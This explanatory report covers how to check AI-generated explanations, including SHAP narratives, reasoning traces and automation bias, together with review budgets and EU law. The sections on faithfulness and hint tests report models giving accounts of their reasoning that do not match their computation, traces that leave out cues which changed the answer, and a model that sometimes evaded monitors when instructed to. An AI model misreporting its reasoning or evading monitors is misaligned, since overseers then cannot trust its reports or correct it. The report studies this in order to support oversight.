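# Checking AI-Generated Explanations: Expert Validation, Ethical Judgement and Automation Bias

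## What AI-generated explanations are and why they need checking

An AI-generated explanation is AI-written text about why an AI system gave an output or how the system works. People use these explanations to decide whether to trust a loan decision, a diagnosis or a whole model. An explanation can be fluent and consistent with everything the reader knows about the subject but still misdescribe the system.

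When researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model made by Anthropic, for 36 + 59, it correctly answered 95. Asked how it got there, it wrote that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and then added the tens. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a different process, based on the model's internal activity. Two paths ran in parallel, one estimating the sum roughly and the other working out the last digit exactly, and the model combined their results. Neither path matches the school method the model described. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations people had written, but had to learn to do arithmetic without such a guide.

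Anthropic warns that its method captures only a fraction of the computation and may introduce artefacts. Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, calls the 2025 circuit evidence suggestive, not definitive. Dalton's own tests on Olmo-3-7B, an open model, found that carries can be read from its internal activity, but swapping this information between problems did not reliably change the answer as column addition would predict. One method never produced the predicted answer in 64 trials, and another did so at most 12.5% of the time. So a model may contain something like a carry without anyone being able to show that the model uses it. *The Shape of Addition* (2026) reports that in another open model, Qwen3-4B, column sums and carries seem to emerge together, which also fits poorly with a step-by-step account. The exact mechanism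 is unsettled, but the mismatch with the written account looks real. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) lists failures to describe their own calculations among the known limits of models' self-reports, some of which are confabulation, meaning specific, fluent claims with no basis in the system or the input.

### The main kinds

Many current models write a long intermediate text, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, before they answer. Because the trace comes first, it can influence the answer, which is a reason to expect it to be more faithful than an explanation written afterwards. However, *Introspective Coupling* (2026) notes that both kinds of explanation can be unfaithful to the real decision process. Users of commercial models often see only a short summary of the trace. According to *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026),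 a cheaper and less capable model typically writes this summary. Its readers therefore rely on both the summary and a trace they cannot see.

A post-hoc rationale is an explanation written after the answer to justify it. Examples include Claude's claim that it carried the 1 and the paragraph a chatbot writes when a user asks why it recommended one treatment over another.

Another kind of explanation, feature attribution, gives each input a number for how much it moved a prediction up or down. The most common method is SHAP (Shapley additive explanations). SHAP starts from a base value φ₀, the model's average prediction over a reference set of cases, and adds one contribution per input so that the total equals the prediction: f(x) = φ₀ + φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φₙ. Each contribution is the average change in the prediction when that input is revealed, across every possible order of revealing the inputs.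 For example, an invented loan model has two inputs and a base value of 20% risk of default. Revealing a missed payment first raises the prediction to 35%, and then revealing a high salary lowers it to 23%. In the other order, the salary lowers the prediction to 14% and the missed payment raises it to 23%. The missed payment added 15 points in one order and 9 in the other, so its contribution is +12. The salary took off 12 and 6, so its contribution is −9, and 20 + 12 − 9 = 23. The +12 describes how the missed payment affected the model's prediction and does not show that missed payments cause defaults.

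A table of feature contributions is hard for a loan officer to read, so developers use language models to turn it into prose. *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (2026) compares this prose with the table on each feature's rank, sign (up or down) and value. In *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026), every model stated at least 90% of feature values correctly on every dataset. Sign errors were more common, and 86% of them presented a feature that had counted in the person's favour as a reason for the adverse decision. On German Credit, a public dataset of loan applicants, 43% of the sign errors came from three entries that sound bad but had helped the applicant: no checking account, no or unknown savings, and a "critical" credit history. These errors match what a reader would expect about a refused applicant, so the reader would miss them.

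SHAP can also expose errors in post-hoc rationales. *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do* (2025) had language models classify financial records and report which way each feature had pushed the result. Some models reported a positive effect where SHAP showed a strongly negative one. The paper attributes this to the models relying on what the feature names suggest rather than on how the features behaved in the data.

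AI can also write descriptions of a model's internal activity. Anthropic's researchers needed a few hours to understand the circuits behind a single prompt of some tens of words, so there is an obvious reason to have AI write the description. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) trained models to describe their own internal activity, and natural language autoencoders also turn internal activity into sentences. The final kind of explanation is the report an AI agent writes after auditing another model. The agent questions and tests the target model, often over many exchanges. A person who reads the report has to trust the agent's choice of tests and its account of the results, and can usually repeat only a few of the tests.

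### Right, faithful and plausible

Whether an AI's answer is right, whether its explanation is faithful and whether that explanation is plausible are three separate questions. Faithfulness is how well the explanation matches what produced the output, and plausibility is how convincing it seems to a reader, whether or not it is faithful. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, also distinguishes faithfulness from plausibility. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, add that plausibility depends on the reader, since technical vocabulary may convince a layperson while a doctor sees flawed reasoning.

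A system that keeps getting the right answer is not necessarily reasoning as it claims to. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) tested whether correct answers come with valid reasoning traces. They trained small models on synthetic school mathematics problems, where a program can check every step of a trace. On the hardest problems, 31.6% of the correct answers came with an invalid trace. More than half of those traces passed every check of form and arithmetic and failed only because a step used the wrong quantities. In another run, the researchers trained models on traces taken from unrelated problems. These models never wrote a valid trace, but still answered 82% of problems of the familiar kind correctly, mostly the short ones. The models were the size of GPT-2, tiny by current standards, and the experiment measured whether a trace was a sound derivation,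 not whether it faithfully described the model's computation. But if a correct answer does not guarantee even a sound derivation, it can hardly guarantee a faithful description.

Answers and explanations can thus go wrong independently. The table gives an example of each combination. Three come from Anthropic's tracing work, and the loan example is invented.

| | Explanation faithful | Explanation not faithful |
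|---|---|---|
| **Answer right** | Claude finds the square root of 0.64 and writes that it went by way of the square root of 64. Tracing shows that step inside the model. | Claude answers 95 to 36 + 59 and writes that it carried the 1. Tracing shows two parallel paths instead. |
| **Answer wrong** | A loan model refuses a sound applicant because it treats a short time in the current job as a grave risk. The explanation gives that reason, and it is the real one. | Claude receives a false hint about a hard cosine problem. It works backwards from the hint and writes steps that appear to lead there. |

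All four explanations read well, and a reader who judges by plausibility cannot tell from the wording which cell an explanation belongs in. Suppose someone wrote a program that did add column by column, and had it print the same sentence about carrying the 1. The sentence would be faithful for that program, though its wording is identical. Careful reading cannot distinguish the two cases because the difference is in the computation, which the reader cannot see.

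Experts can recognise a wrong answer, but they cannot tell from the text of an explanation what the system did. A mathematician with a calculator will find that the cosine is wrong, and an experienced lender may see that the applicant was sound. Expertise can even mislead. The lender may dismiss the reason about the short time in the job as too silly to be the real one, when it is accurate and would lead an engineer to the fault. Anyone who keeps only the plausible explanations risks discarding those that expose a defect. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) makes the related point that a trace may reflect what the model relied on and still be incorrect.

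There are reasons to expect AI-generated explanations to be more plausible than faithful. Herrewijnen and colleagues point out that developers optimise language models to produce coherent, helpful text, and that the models tend to agree with their users. They also argue that a model generates its explanation by the same process as its answer, with no access to information about that process. This last claim is probably too strong as a general rule, because *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* found evidence that models trained to explain themselves use privileged access to their own internal mechanisms.

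Ordinary self-explanations also carry information about how models decide. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) examined whether seeing a model's explanation helps a second model predict the first one's behaviour. It did for every model tested, and for the best of them the explanations corrected roughly a third of the wrong predictions and left the rest uncorrected. Because this result is an average, a reader cannot use it to tell whether a particular explanation is informative.

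### Automation bias

People who work with automated systems often accept the output instead of checking it themselves. This tendency, called automation bias, can affect the reviewer who decides whether an explanation may be used, and it leads to two kinds of error. An error of commission is acting on wrong advice, even when other available information contradicts it. An error of omission is missing a problem because the system did not flag it. For example, a reviewer makes an error of commission by approving a loan refusal "because of low income" when payslips in the file show a high income. If the model relied on the applicant's postcode, but the explanation doesn't mention it and the reviewer never asks about it, the reviewer makes an error of omission. Errors of omission are harder to guard against because nothing in the explanation prompts the reviewer to check.

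Much of the early research concerned aircraft cockpits. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, compared people doing a simulated flight task with and without a computer that monitored the system and recommended decisions. Those who had no computer outperformed those who had a very reliable but imperfect one. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) reports that 80 student volunteers used a basic flight simulator, half of them with the aid. The experiment shows that people can perform worse with a good aid than without one. However, the participants were not airline pilots, and reading a flight display differs from reading prose, so measured rates of deference to AI explanations have to come from newer trials.

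The underlying difficulty had arisen earlier in process control, the running of chemical plants and power stations. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) argued that designers automate whatever they can and leave the operator with the rest, much of which is watching the automatic system in case it fails. People do this badly. Bainbridge cited vigilance studies in which even highly motivated people could not keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where little happens. Keeping a log does not solve this, because operators can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Skills also fade without use, so the person who must step in when something unusual happens is out of practice.

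Bainbridge raises a deeper objection in the same paper. If a plant installs a computer because it decides better and faster than the operator, the operator has no good basis for judging its decisions. "The human monitor has been given an impossible task," Bainbridge wrote. The operator could follow the details only if the computer used methods and a speed that a person can follow, even where those were not the most efficient. AI-generated explanations, which present a system's decisions as steps a person can read, could solve this problem only if the system actually took those steps. In the 36 + 59 example, someone checking the carried 1 would have been checking a procedure that the model had not used.

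Bainbridge also warned that automatic control can hide a failure by compensating for it until the trend is beyond control. On a China Airlines flight, one engine lost power and the autopilot lowered the left wing to correct for it, which hid the fault from the crew. When the autopilot disengaged, the aircraft rolled to the right and descended steeply. A fluent rationale for a bad decision can similarly hide the oddity that would have made a reviewer stop.

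### More text than anyone can read

A reviewer who spends ten minutes on each explanation can check 48 in an eight-hour day without breaks. A lender that makes 2,000 automated decisions a day, each with a paragraph of reasons, would need 42 such reviewers, while a language model can write another 2,000 paragraphs at little extra cost. Ten minutes is also an optimistic estimate if the explanation is a reasoning trace. Participants in the user research for *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) called traces too long, repetitive and poorly structured, and several could not follow them from premises to conclusions. *ReTrace* (2025) describes raw traces as "rarely readable at scale". Its structured visualisations reduced the effort for 18 participants, who also summarised the model's strategy better than they did from the raw text.

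Better displays and shorter summaries save readers time, but somebody also has to check the AI-written summaries for accuracy. Hiring more readers does not solve the problem if they read only for plausibility. Expert attention is scarce, and an organisation that spreads it evenly over every explanation will give each one too little to find the errors that matter.

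## Deciding which explanations need a human reviewer

An organisation that cannot read every explanation has to decide how to handle each kind. It can release the explanations once they pass machine checks, have reviewers read a sample, have reviewers read them all, or not use the AI system for that purpose. The last option may be the right one when checking the explanations would cost too much, but it is easy to overlook because the organisation has usually bought the system before anyone plans a review.

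A reviewer who reads every loan letter before it goes out can stop a wrong one. A reviewer who reads one letter in twenty learns roughly how often the letters are wrong and may find a fault that the developers can fix, but won't catch errors in the other applicants' letters.

### The criteria

The harm that matters here comes from the explanation and can differ from the harm of a wrong decision. Suppose a lender's model counts the lack of a checking account in an applicant's favour, as happened with the German Credit dataset, but her refusal letter says it counted against her. Even if the refusal was sound, the letter could lead her to open an account, apply again and get a worse score.

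An explanation that supports an irreversible action needs human review before anyone acts on it. A lender that relied on a wrong explanation can send a corrected letter and reopen the application, but a surgeon who operated because of one cannot undo the operation. Reviewing a sample of explanations afterwards would be too late to protect that patient.

Whether an explanation needs a human reviewer also depends on whether a program can check it. If a letter restates a table of feature contributions, a program can compare every letter with its table more reliably than a tired reader can. People are more useful for questions the program can't answer, such as whether a "critical" credit history means the same thing to the applicant as it does in the dataset.

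Human review saves time only if checking the AI's work, and redoing the cases sent back, takes less time than having a person do all the work. Let c be the minutes a check takes, r the minutes a person needs to do the job unaided, and f the share of cases the reviewer sends back to be done from scratch. Review saves time only if c + f × r is less than r. A loan officer who needs 6 minutes to check a case and 20 to decide it herself, and who sends back one case in ten, spends an average of 8 minutes per case. If the check took 19 minutes, the average would be 21, and it would be faster for her to decide every case herself. Slow checks also tempt reviewers to skip them. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026), an opinion piece, cites a Stanford analysis that reportedly found that explanations reduce over-reliance (accepting AI output that is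 wrong) only under certain conditions, especially when using the explanation is easier than doing the task and when people have a real incentive to scrutinise the output. This is consistent with comparing the time needed to check with the time needed to do the work.

If the loan officer decides the application herself, she can give her own reasons, but a letter explaining why the model refused an applicant still needs to be checked by testing the model.

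The need for a reviewer also depends on who relies on the explanation. An engineer looking for a bug treats it as a lead and soon finds out if it is wrong. A rejected applicant has nothing to compare it with and may plan the next year around it.

Finally, some explanations require a value judgement. A program can show that an applicant's postcode raised the predicted risk, but not whether a lender ought to count postcodes. A person has to decide that, but the lender can do it once for the whole class of letters and have a program flag any that mention postcode.

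These criteria do not add up to a score, and organisations will weigh them differently. A useful first question is whether any person or program can check the explanation, because if none can, the other questions only determine how bad it would be to go ahead. The table applies the criteria to some invented cases.

| Explanation | What decides the matter | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Prose summary of feature contributions on an engineer's dashboard | A program can test it, and the engineer will run into any error | Release after machine checks |
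| A shop chatbot's reason for suggesting one product over another | No good machine test, but little harm and an easy remedy | Review a sample |
| Letter telling a loan applicant why the lender refused | The applicant relies on it, and a program can test only part of it | Machine checks on all, then people read those most likely to be wrong |
| Reply to an applicant who has formally asked for the reasons | The applicant may use it to contest the refusal, and such requests are few | Review every item |
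| Rationale for an irreversible treatment that the doctor cannot test against the patient's records | Grave harm, no remedy and no workable check | Do not use the system |

### A review budget, worked through

The loan letters in the middle row are the hardest case because a lot depends on them, but there are too many to read. In an illustrative example, a lender issues 10,000 explanations a month, of which 400 (4%) are wrong. Reading one takes 6 minutes, so reading them all would take 1,000 hours. The lender has 150 hours, enough to read 1,500 explanations, or 15%.

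If reviewers pick those 1,500 at random, they will read about 15% of the wrong ones, which is 60. Suppose instead that the lender has a risk score, a number used to rank explanations by how likely they are to be wrong, and that 60% of the errors fall in the top 15% of the ranking. Reviewers who start at the top would then read 240 wrong explanations in the same 150 hours. Suppose also that they catch 70% of the wrong explanations they read.

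| | Hours | Wrong explanations read | Stopped | Released |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,500 chosen at random | 150 | 60 | 42 | 358 |
| 1,500 chosen by risk score | 150 | 240 | 168 | 232 |
| All 10,000 | 1,000 | 400 | 280 | 120 |

The number of errors stopped is 10,000 explanations × 0.04 wrong × 0.60 reached by the reviewers × 0.70 caught = 168. Stopping each error takes about 54 minutes of reading with the risk score and a little over three and a half hours with a random choice. Reading everything takes as long per error as a random choice, because full review is no more selective.

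Of the 232 wrong explanations that get through, nobody read 160, and reviewers read and approved the other 72. More hours would help only with the 160, and not by much. If the lender added 100 hours and spent them on a random part of the unread pile, reviewers would read about 19 more wrong explanations and stop 13 of them. If reviewers instead caught 90% of the wrong explanations they read, they would stop 48 more without any extra hours. A manager cannot simply order that improvement, but the comparison suggests that helping reviewers catch more errors deserves at least as much effort as adding hours.

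A machine test can do better than either. Suppose it catches half of the 400 errors before review, and the risk score ranks the remaining 200 as well as before. Reviewers then see 120 of those errors and stop 84, so 116 are released, slightly fewer than the 120 released when people read all 10,000 explanations without the test. The assumption about the score is optimistic, because the test and the score may catch the same easy errors and leave the hard ones scattered through the ranking.

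The 60% is the least certain number in the example. If only 30% of the errors fell in the top 15%, reviewers would stop 84 and release 316. If a lender builds its score from errors that reviewers caught in the past, the score will be poor at finding the kind they never notice, such as a plausible sign error. Part of the 150 hours should therefore go to reviewing explanations drawn at random, which also lets the lender estimate the overall error rate.

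Some errors do more harm than others, which the example does not account for. A letter with a 2% chance of being wrong and ten units of harm if it is (0.2 units expected) should be reviewed before one with a 10% chance and one unit of harm (0.1 units expected). Ranking by probability alone would reverse this order.

### What European law requires

For decisions about people in the European Union, the law partly determines which explanations need a human reviewer. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied to personal data since 2018. The AI Act, adopted in 2024, adds duties for AI systems it classes as high-risk, including those that assess a person's creditworthiness. Neither law includes a general requirement that a person read every AI-generated explanation.

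Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision with legal or similarly significant effects if it is based solely on automated processing. This right does not apply where a contract requires such a decision, the law authorises it with safeguards, or the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Article 15(1)(h) entitles the person to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

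In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice made it harder for lenders to avoid the two articles by having a clerk sign each refusal. The case concerned the German credit bureau SCHUFA. According to Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, the court ruled that a credit score counts as an automated decision in itself if a third party "draws strongly" on it to make, carry out or end a contract.

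In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union clarified what the information has to contain. A mobile operator in Austria had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found her not creditworthy enough. The information Dun & Bradstreet later gave her, including a score, suggested that her credit standing was very good. The Vienna court that referred the case saw clear signs that this information was incorrect.

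The Court of Justice of the European Union held that the customer could require an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The word "actually" amounts to a requirement of faithfulness, so a plausible account of how credit scoring generally works would not be enough. A complex formula or a description of every step would also fall short, since neither is concise and intelligible. The Court's press release on the ruling, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), says it could be appropriate to tell people how far a change in their data would have led to a different result. This is close to a counterfactual test, in which someone changes an input and sees whether the output changes as the explanation implies. A lender that runs such tests to check its letters could include the results in them.

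An expert appointed by the Vienna court had wanted the customer to receive much more, including the formula, her value on each factor, and a list of scores from the six months before and after hers, so that she could verify the explanation. The Court of Justice did not adopt those disclosures as the standard. If a company objects that the information contains trade secrets, it must give the information to the authority or court, which decides how much the customer may see. Many people will therefore receive a short, readable explanation that they cannot check. In practice, the company has to make sure the explanation is faithful before sending it.

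A company can defend a sampling policy by its average results, but each customer has an individual right to an explanation, and a good average doesn't help the 232 people whose letters are wrong. The company could reconcile the two by reading every reply to a formal request and sampling the rest. If 200 of the 10,000 applicants made such a request, reading the replies would take 20 of the 150 hours in the review budget.

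Article 14 of the EU AI Act (consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page) requires providers, the companies that develop high-risk systems, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Oversight must be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use", which leaves room for checking only a sample of explanations when little is at stake. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, stop it, and decide not to use it in a particular situation.

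Article 14 also names automation bias and requires that overseers be able to remain aware of it. But people can be aware of a bias and still fail to resist it, and the article sets no minimum share of errors that overseers must catch. It also addresses the provider's design, while the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, controls much of what makes people defer, such as a heavy caseload. Article 26 partly fills this gap by requiring deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

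The Act requires people to check every output in one case, when a system identifies someone remotely by biometrics, such as their face. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national law can lift this rule as disproportionate in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum. The two people confirm the identification, not any explanation of it, but the same reasoning applies to explanations. A false match can seriously harm the person, and a trained reviewer can check a match quickly.

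Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions based on the output of a high-risk AI system listed in Annex III, except systems for critical infrastructure. The decision must affect the person legally or in a similarly significant way, and the person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can then ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, Article 86 does not require the decision to be solely automated, so it can apply to a loan refusal that an officer made after reading the model's output. It applies only where other EU law does not already provide the right, and AlgoSoc, a research programme on algorithms and public values, has published an argument that it may therefore have limited practical effect beside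 the GDPR.

The European Union's *Regulation 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed the core duties for high-risk systems, including Articles 14 and 26, which had been due to apply from 2 August 2026. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the systems listed in Annex III, such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by the safety laws listed in Annex I, such as medical devices. A system already on the market before the relevant date is exempt unless its design later changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

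It is unclear whether a refused applicant could rely on Article 86 before December 2027. The Omnibus does not postpone the article, and Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* notes that duties the amendments do not specifically address keep their dates, which for Article 86 means 2 August 2026. But the right depends on a system being high-risk, and the rules that define high-risk systems do not apply until December 2027. The GDPR rights apply now. Changes to the GDPR proposed in the same legislative package were still under negotiation when White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* described them.

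### Whether requiring human oversight makes things worse

All of these rules depend on a person in the right position being able to catch the system's errors. Green (2021) surveyed 41 policies that call for human oversight of government algorithms. On the evidence Green reviewed, people cannot perform the oversight these policies require, and judging an algorithm's output can be harder than making the decision without it. Bainbridge made a similar point about the plant operator.

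Green also claims that oversight rules which fail in this way do damage by making faulty or controversial systems look acceptable. One of Green's examples is the *Loomis* case, in which the Supreme Court of Wisconsin allowed judges to consider a proprietary risk score at sentencing, partly because they could still disregard it. The court relied on judges as the safeguard, but nobody had to show that they could tell a good score from a bad one. When something goes wrong, the blame tends to fall on the human overseer, while the vendor that built the system and the agency that chose it avoid responsibility.

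In the worked example, trained staff never read 85% of the lender's explanations, and the lender releases more than half of the wrong ones. It could still truthfully tell its regulator that trained staff review its explanations before release. Time pressure makes this worse. The Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025) quotes Green as saying that human overseers "are on a tight schedule" with many cases to review.

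Supporters of oversight rules can reply that the AI Act requires overseers to have the competence, authority and practical means to override the system, which is much more than a person's presence. Green's survey predates the Act's adoption, and Green accepts that better design can improve oversight. Spatola, who shares the worry that governments confuse "human presence with human judgment", also proposes repairing oversight rather than abandoning it, for instance by testing whether officials can still detect failures after long exposure to a system. The strength of this reply depends on the quality of the testing, and the Act sets no minimum for how many errors a reviewer has to catch.

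Another reply is that human oversight is not meant to be the only safeguard against a bad system. Article 14 is aimed in particular at risks that remain after the Act's other requirements, such as those on accuracy and data quality, have been applied. That is a fair reading, but most of those requirements are in the same postponed part of the Act. Until they apply, a deployer may be relying on the human reviewer for more than the legislators intended.

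Accountability seems the strongest argument for requiring human review. If the law did not require a person with the power to intervene, someone refused by an automated system might have nobody to appeal to. Even imperfect review is better than none, and in the worked example it stops 168 wrong explanations a month from going out.

Green and the defenders are partly making different comparisons. If the lender would run the system with or without reviewers, the 168 wrong explanations that reviewers catch are a clear gain. But if the board approved the system only because someone promised that people would check its output, then without that promise there would have been no system and no wrong explanations, and the 232 that reviewers miss are a harm that came from believing it. The detection rate alone is not enough to decide which comparison is right, because that depends on how the organisation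 came to adopt the system.

Green proposes that before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and show evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public would then review and approve that justification through a democratic process. A private lender has no electorate to consult, but it can gather evidence by giving reviewers a batch of explanations with known errors and counting how many of the errors the reviewers catch. If they catch too few, human review does not justify using the system for those decisions, and the lender should not use it for them.

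## Machine tests to run before an expert reads the explanation

A lender can run some machine tests on every letter and hold back the letters that fail. Other tests measure the model and produce a rate, such as how often its reasoning traces leave out something that changed the answer. Reviewers can't use a rate to identify which letter is wrong, but the lender can use it to decide how far to rely on the model's explanations in general before an expert reads any of them.

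### Hint tests for reasoning traces

A hint test checks whether a model's reasoning trace mentions a cue added to the prompt. The tester asks the model some multiple-choice questions, then asks them again with a cue that points to a wrong option, such as a note that a Stanford professor favours B. If the answer switches to the cued option, the cue probably caused the change, and a faithful trace should mention it. The disclosure rate is the share of switched answers whose traces mention the cue.

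Suppose a tester asks 200 questions and 40 answers switch to the cued option. If 10 of those 40 traces mention the cue, disclosure is 10/40, or 25%. The calculation excludes the other 160 questions because nothing shows that the cue affected them. With only 40 cases, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 14% to 40%. Some answers may also have switched by chance, since a model can answer the same question differently from one run to the next, which is why Herrewijnen and colleagues warn against treating a single run as definitive. If the tester repeats the questions without the cue and 4 answers still move to the same option, the cue accounts for only about 36 of the switches, and disclosure is nearer 28%.

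In 2025, Anthropic's researchers reported disclosure rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download). *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) cites these figures and extends the test to 12 open-weight models, using the same six kinds of cue on 498 questions. A text cue changed the answer in 10,276 cases. The rate at which models disclosed the cue ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale and was only weakly related to model size.

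The disclosure rate in the traces varied widely with the kind of cue. It was 79.4% for a cue presented as a stolen answer key, 53.9% for the professor's opinion, and 35.5% for a claim that the model had chosen the same option in an earlier conversation. This is a problem for lenders, because their files are more likely to contain cues like the two that were disclosed less often, such as a senior colleague's note or an earlier refusal.

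The rate also depends on how disclosure is judged. Young used Claude Sonnet 4 as the main judge and compared it with a pipeline that searched for key phrases and sent unclear cases to a panel of three other models. On the same cases, the disclosure rate was 69.7% according to the judge and 82.6% according to the pipeline. For the professor cue, the pipeline's figure was 97.3%, more than 40 points higher than the judge's. The pipeline accepted any trace containing a matching phrase, while the judge was required to assess whether the reasoning depended on the cue. Young did not have a sample labelled by hand, so it is unclear which figure is more accurate. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in this study, almost twice Anthropic's figure, which Young attributes to more explicit cues, a broader definition of disclosure and possible changes to the model. A buyer can compare two vendors' disclosure rates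 only if both were measured with the same cues and the same judge.

The tester also has to choose which text to examine. A rough keyword count in Young's study found the cue in about 87.5% of traces but only 28.6% of final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. A test of the full trace therefore gives little assurance to a reviewer who sees only the final answer or a summary of the trace.

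Newer models do not necessarily write more revealing traces. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its most capable widely available model, in September 2026. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports tests of monitorability, or how well a second model can infer something about Astra's behaviour from what Astra writes. In the tests that resemble hint tests, OpenAI changed something in the prompt or environment and asked the second model whether the change had influenced Astra's answer. The score counts both the influences the second model detects and the cases where it correctly finds none.

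Averaged over these and other tests, Astra's traces were less monitorable than those of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at most trace lengths. OpenAI attributes most of the decline to Astra's traces being shorter and more often empty or nearly empty, and the gap narrowed when Astra wrote more. The gap remained on a set of health questions called Patient Opinion, where the planted change shifted Astra's answers but the trace gave a rationale that looked independent of the change. However, Astra's final answers to those questions cited the change more often than Sol's did. OpenAI also found that Astra could sometimes evade monitors when instructed to. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says the results underscore the need for auditing techniques "beyond examining the model's chain of thought".

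A high disclosure rate covers only the cues that the tester planted. A model could mention every professor and still never mention the applicant's postcode. The cue can also change what the tester wants to measure. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) examined Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model whose answers agreed with the suggested option on 37% of questions before the cue and 95% after it. With the cue in place, most traces had no step with a consequential effect on the answer. The cue had largely determined the answer, so the test provides little evidence about traces in which the model has to reason its way to one.

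*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* argues that hint tests will also stop being informative as models learn to ignore planted cues. If the cues don't change any answers, there is no disclosure rate to compute. OpenAI already leaves out results from its intervention tests when fewer than 10% of cases show a detectable effect.

A tester can edit the trace instead of the prompt. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) inserted errors into models' reasoning and checked whether the text that followed changed. If a model reaches the same answer after a tester alters a figure in its third step, the answer probably did not depend on that figure. This test needs no cue, but it cannot detect an influence that the trace leaves out, such as a postcode, even if the answer depends on every written step.

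Another option is to compare a model's reasoning traces when it gives opposite answers to the same question. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) compared such pairs, produced under different conditions. Their step-by-step reasoning was 96% as similar as in pairs with the same answer, but the closing statement of what the answer rested on changed. GPT-4o was the only model whose reasoning differed significantly when its answer did. A reviewer normally sees only one trace, so they cannot tell that nearly the same steps could have led to the opposite conclusion.

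### Testing a rationale by changing the input

A counterfactual test can check whether a rationale names the real reason for an answer. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, which had to explain a script containing a function called randomNum(max, min). The model claimed that randomNum(10, 2) returns values from 2 to 9, but the function returns 2 to 11. The names "max" and "min" may have misled the model, so the researchers renamed them "a" and "b", left the arithmetic alone and ran each version 30 times. The error appeared in 26 runs with the original names and in 1 with the new ones.

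A lender can test a refusal letter that cites low income in the same way, by raising the income in the file and running the model again. If the model still refuses, low income alone did not decide the outcome. It may still have contributed, because two other problems in the file might each have been enough for a refusal. If the model now approves the application, income mattered, but the postcode might have too, and checking that would require a second test with the postcode changed. Karvonen and colleagues expect that many of their own system's explanations are partly wrong or miss an important cause, even after 5 to 15 experiments each. They therefore score predictions only against measured changes in behaviour.

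Each of their investigations cost $1 to $2 in computing charges, and cheaper models cut that by more than 90%. At the full price, the lender in the review budget could investigate its 200 formal requests for $200 to $400 a month. Investigating all 10,000 letters would cost $10,000 to $20,000, though a loan model with a fixed list of inputs should be much cheaper to test than a chatbot.

An older group of tests requires the model to give an explanation that can be checked against its behaviour. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) used three kinds of explanation: an edited input that should reverse the answer, a list of the words that mattered, and a version of the input with those words blanked out. The tester gives the altered text back to the model and checks whether it behaves as the explanation implies. The results varied so much by model and dataset that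 the paper advises against trusting such explanations in general. It argues that there is no reason to trust free-form explanations more, since nobody can test them this way.

### Predicting the model from its explanation

Counterfactual simulatability extends the idea to free text. It measures whether someone who has read an explanation can predict what the model will do with a changed input. A predictor, usually another AI model, sees a question, the model's answer and a related question, and guesses the model's answer to the related one. It then guesses again with the explanation in view. The tester runs the model on the related question to find out which guesses were right, and computes:

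gain = (accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it) ÷ (1 − accuracy without it)

If the predictor is right 80% of the time without explanations and 86% with them, it has gained 6 of the 20 percentage points available, so the gain is 30%. A gain of zero means the explanations did not help, and a negative gain means they made the predictor less accurate.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* is the main evidence in favour of self-explanations. It tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of questions, mostly about records such as a patient's test results or an employee's profile. The two records in a pair differed in at most two respects. The gain ranged from 11.0% to 36.5%, and it also varied by subject, averaging 42.8% for diabetes records and 6.0% for moral dilemmas.

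Depending on the model, roughly 5% to 15% of the explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it continued straight ahead and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve. The principle is respectable, so a reviewer who read only the first explanation would have no reason to suspect that the victims' sex had decided the case.

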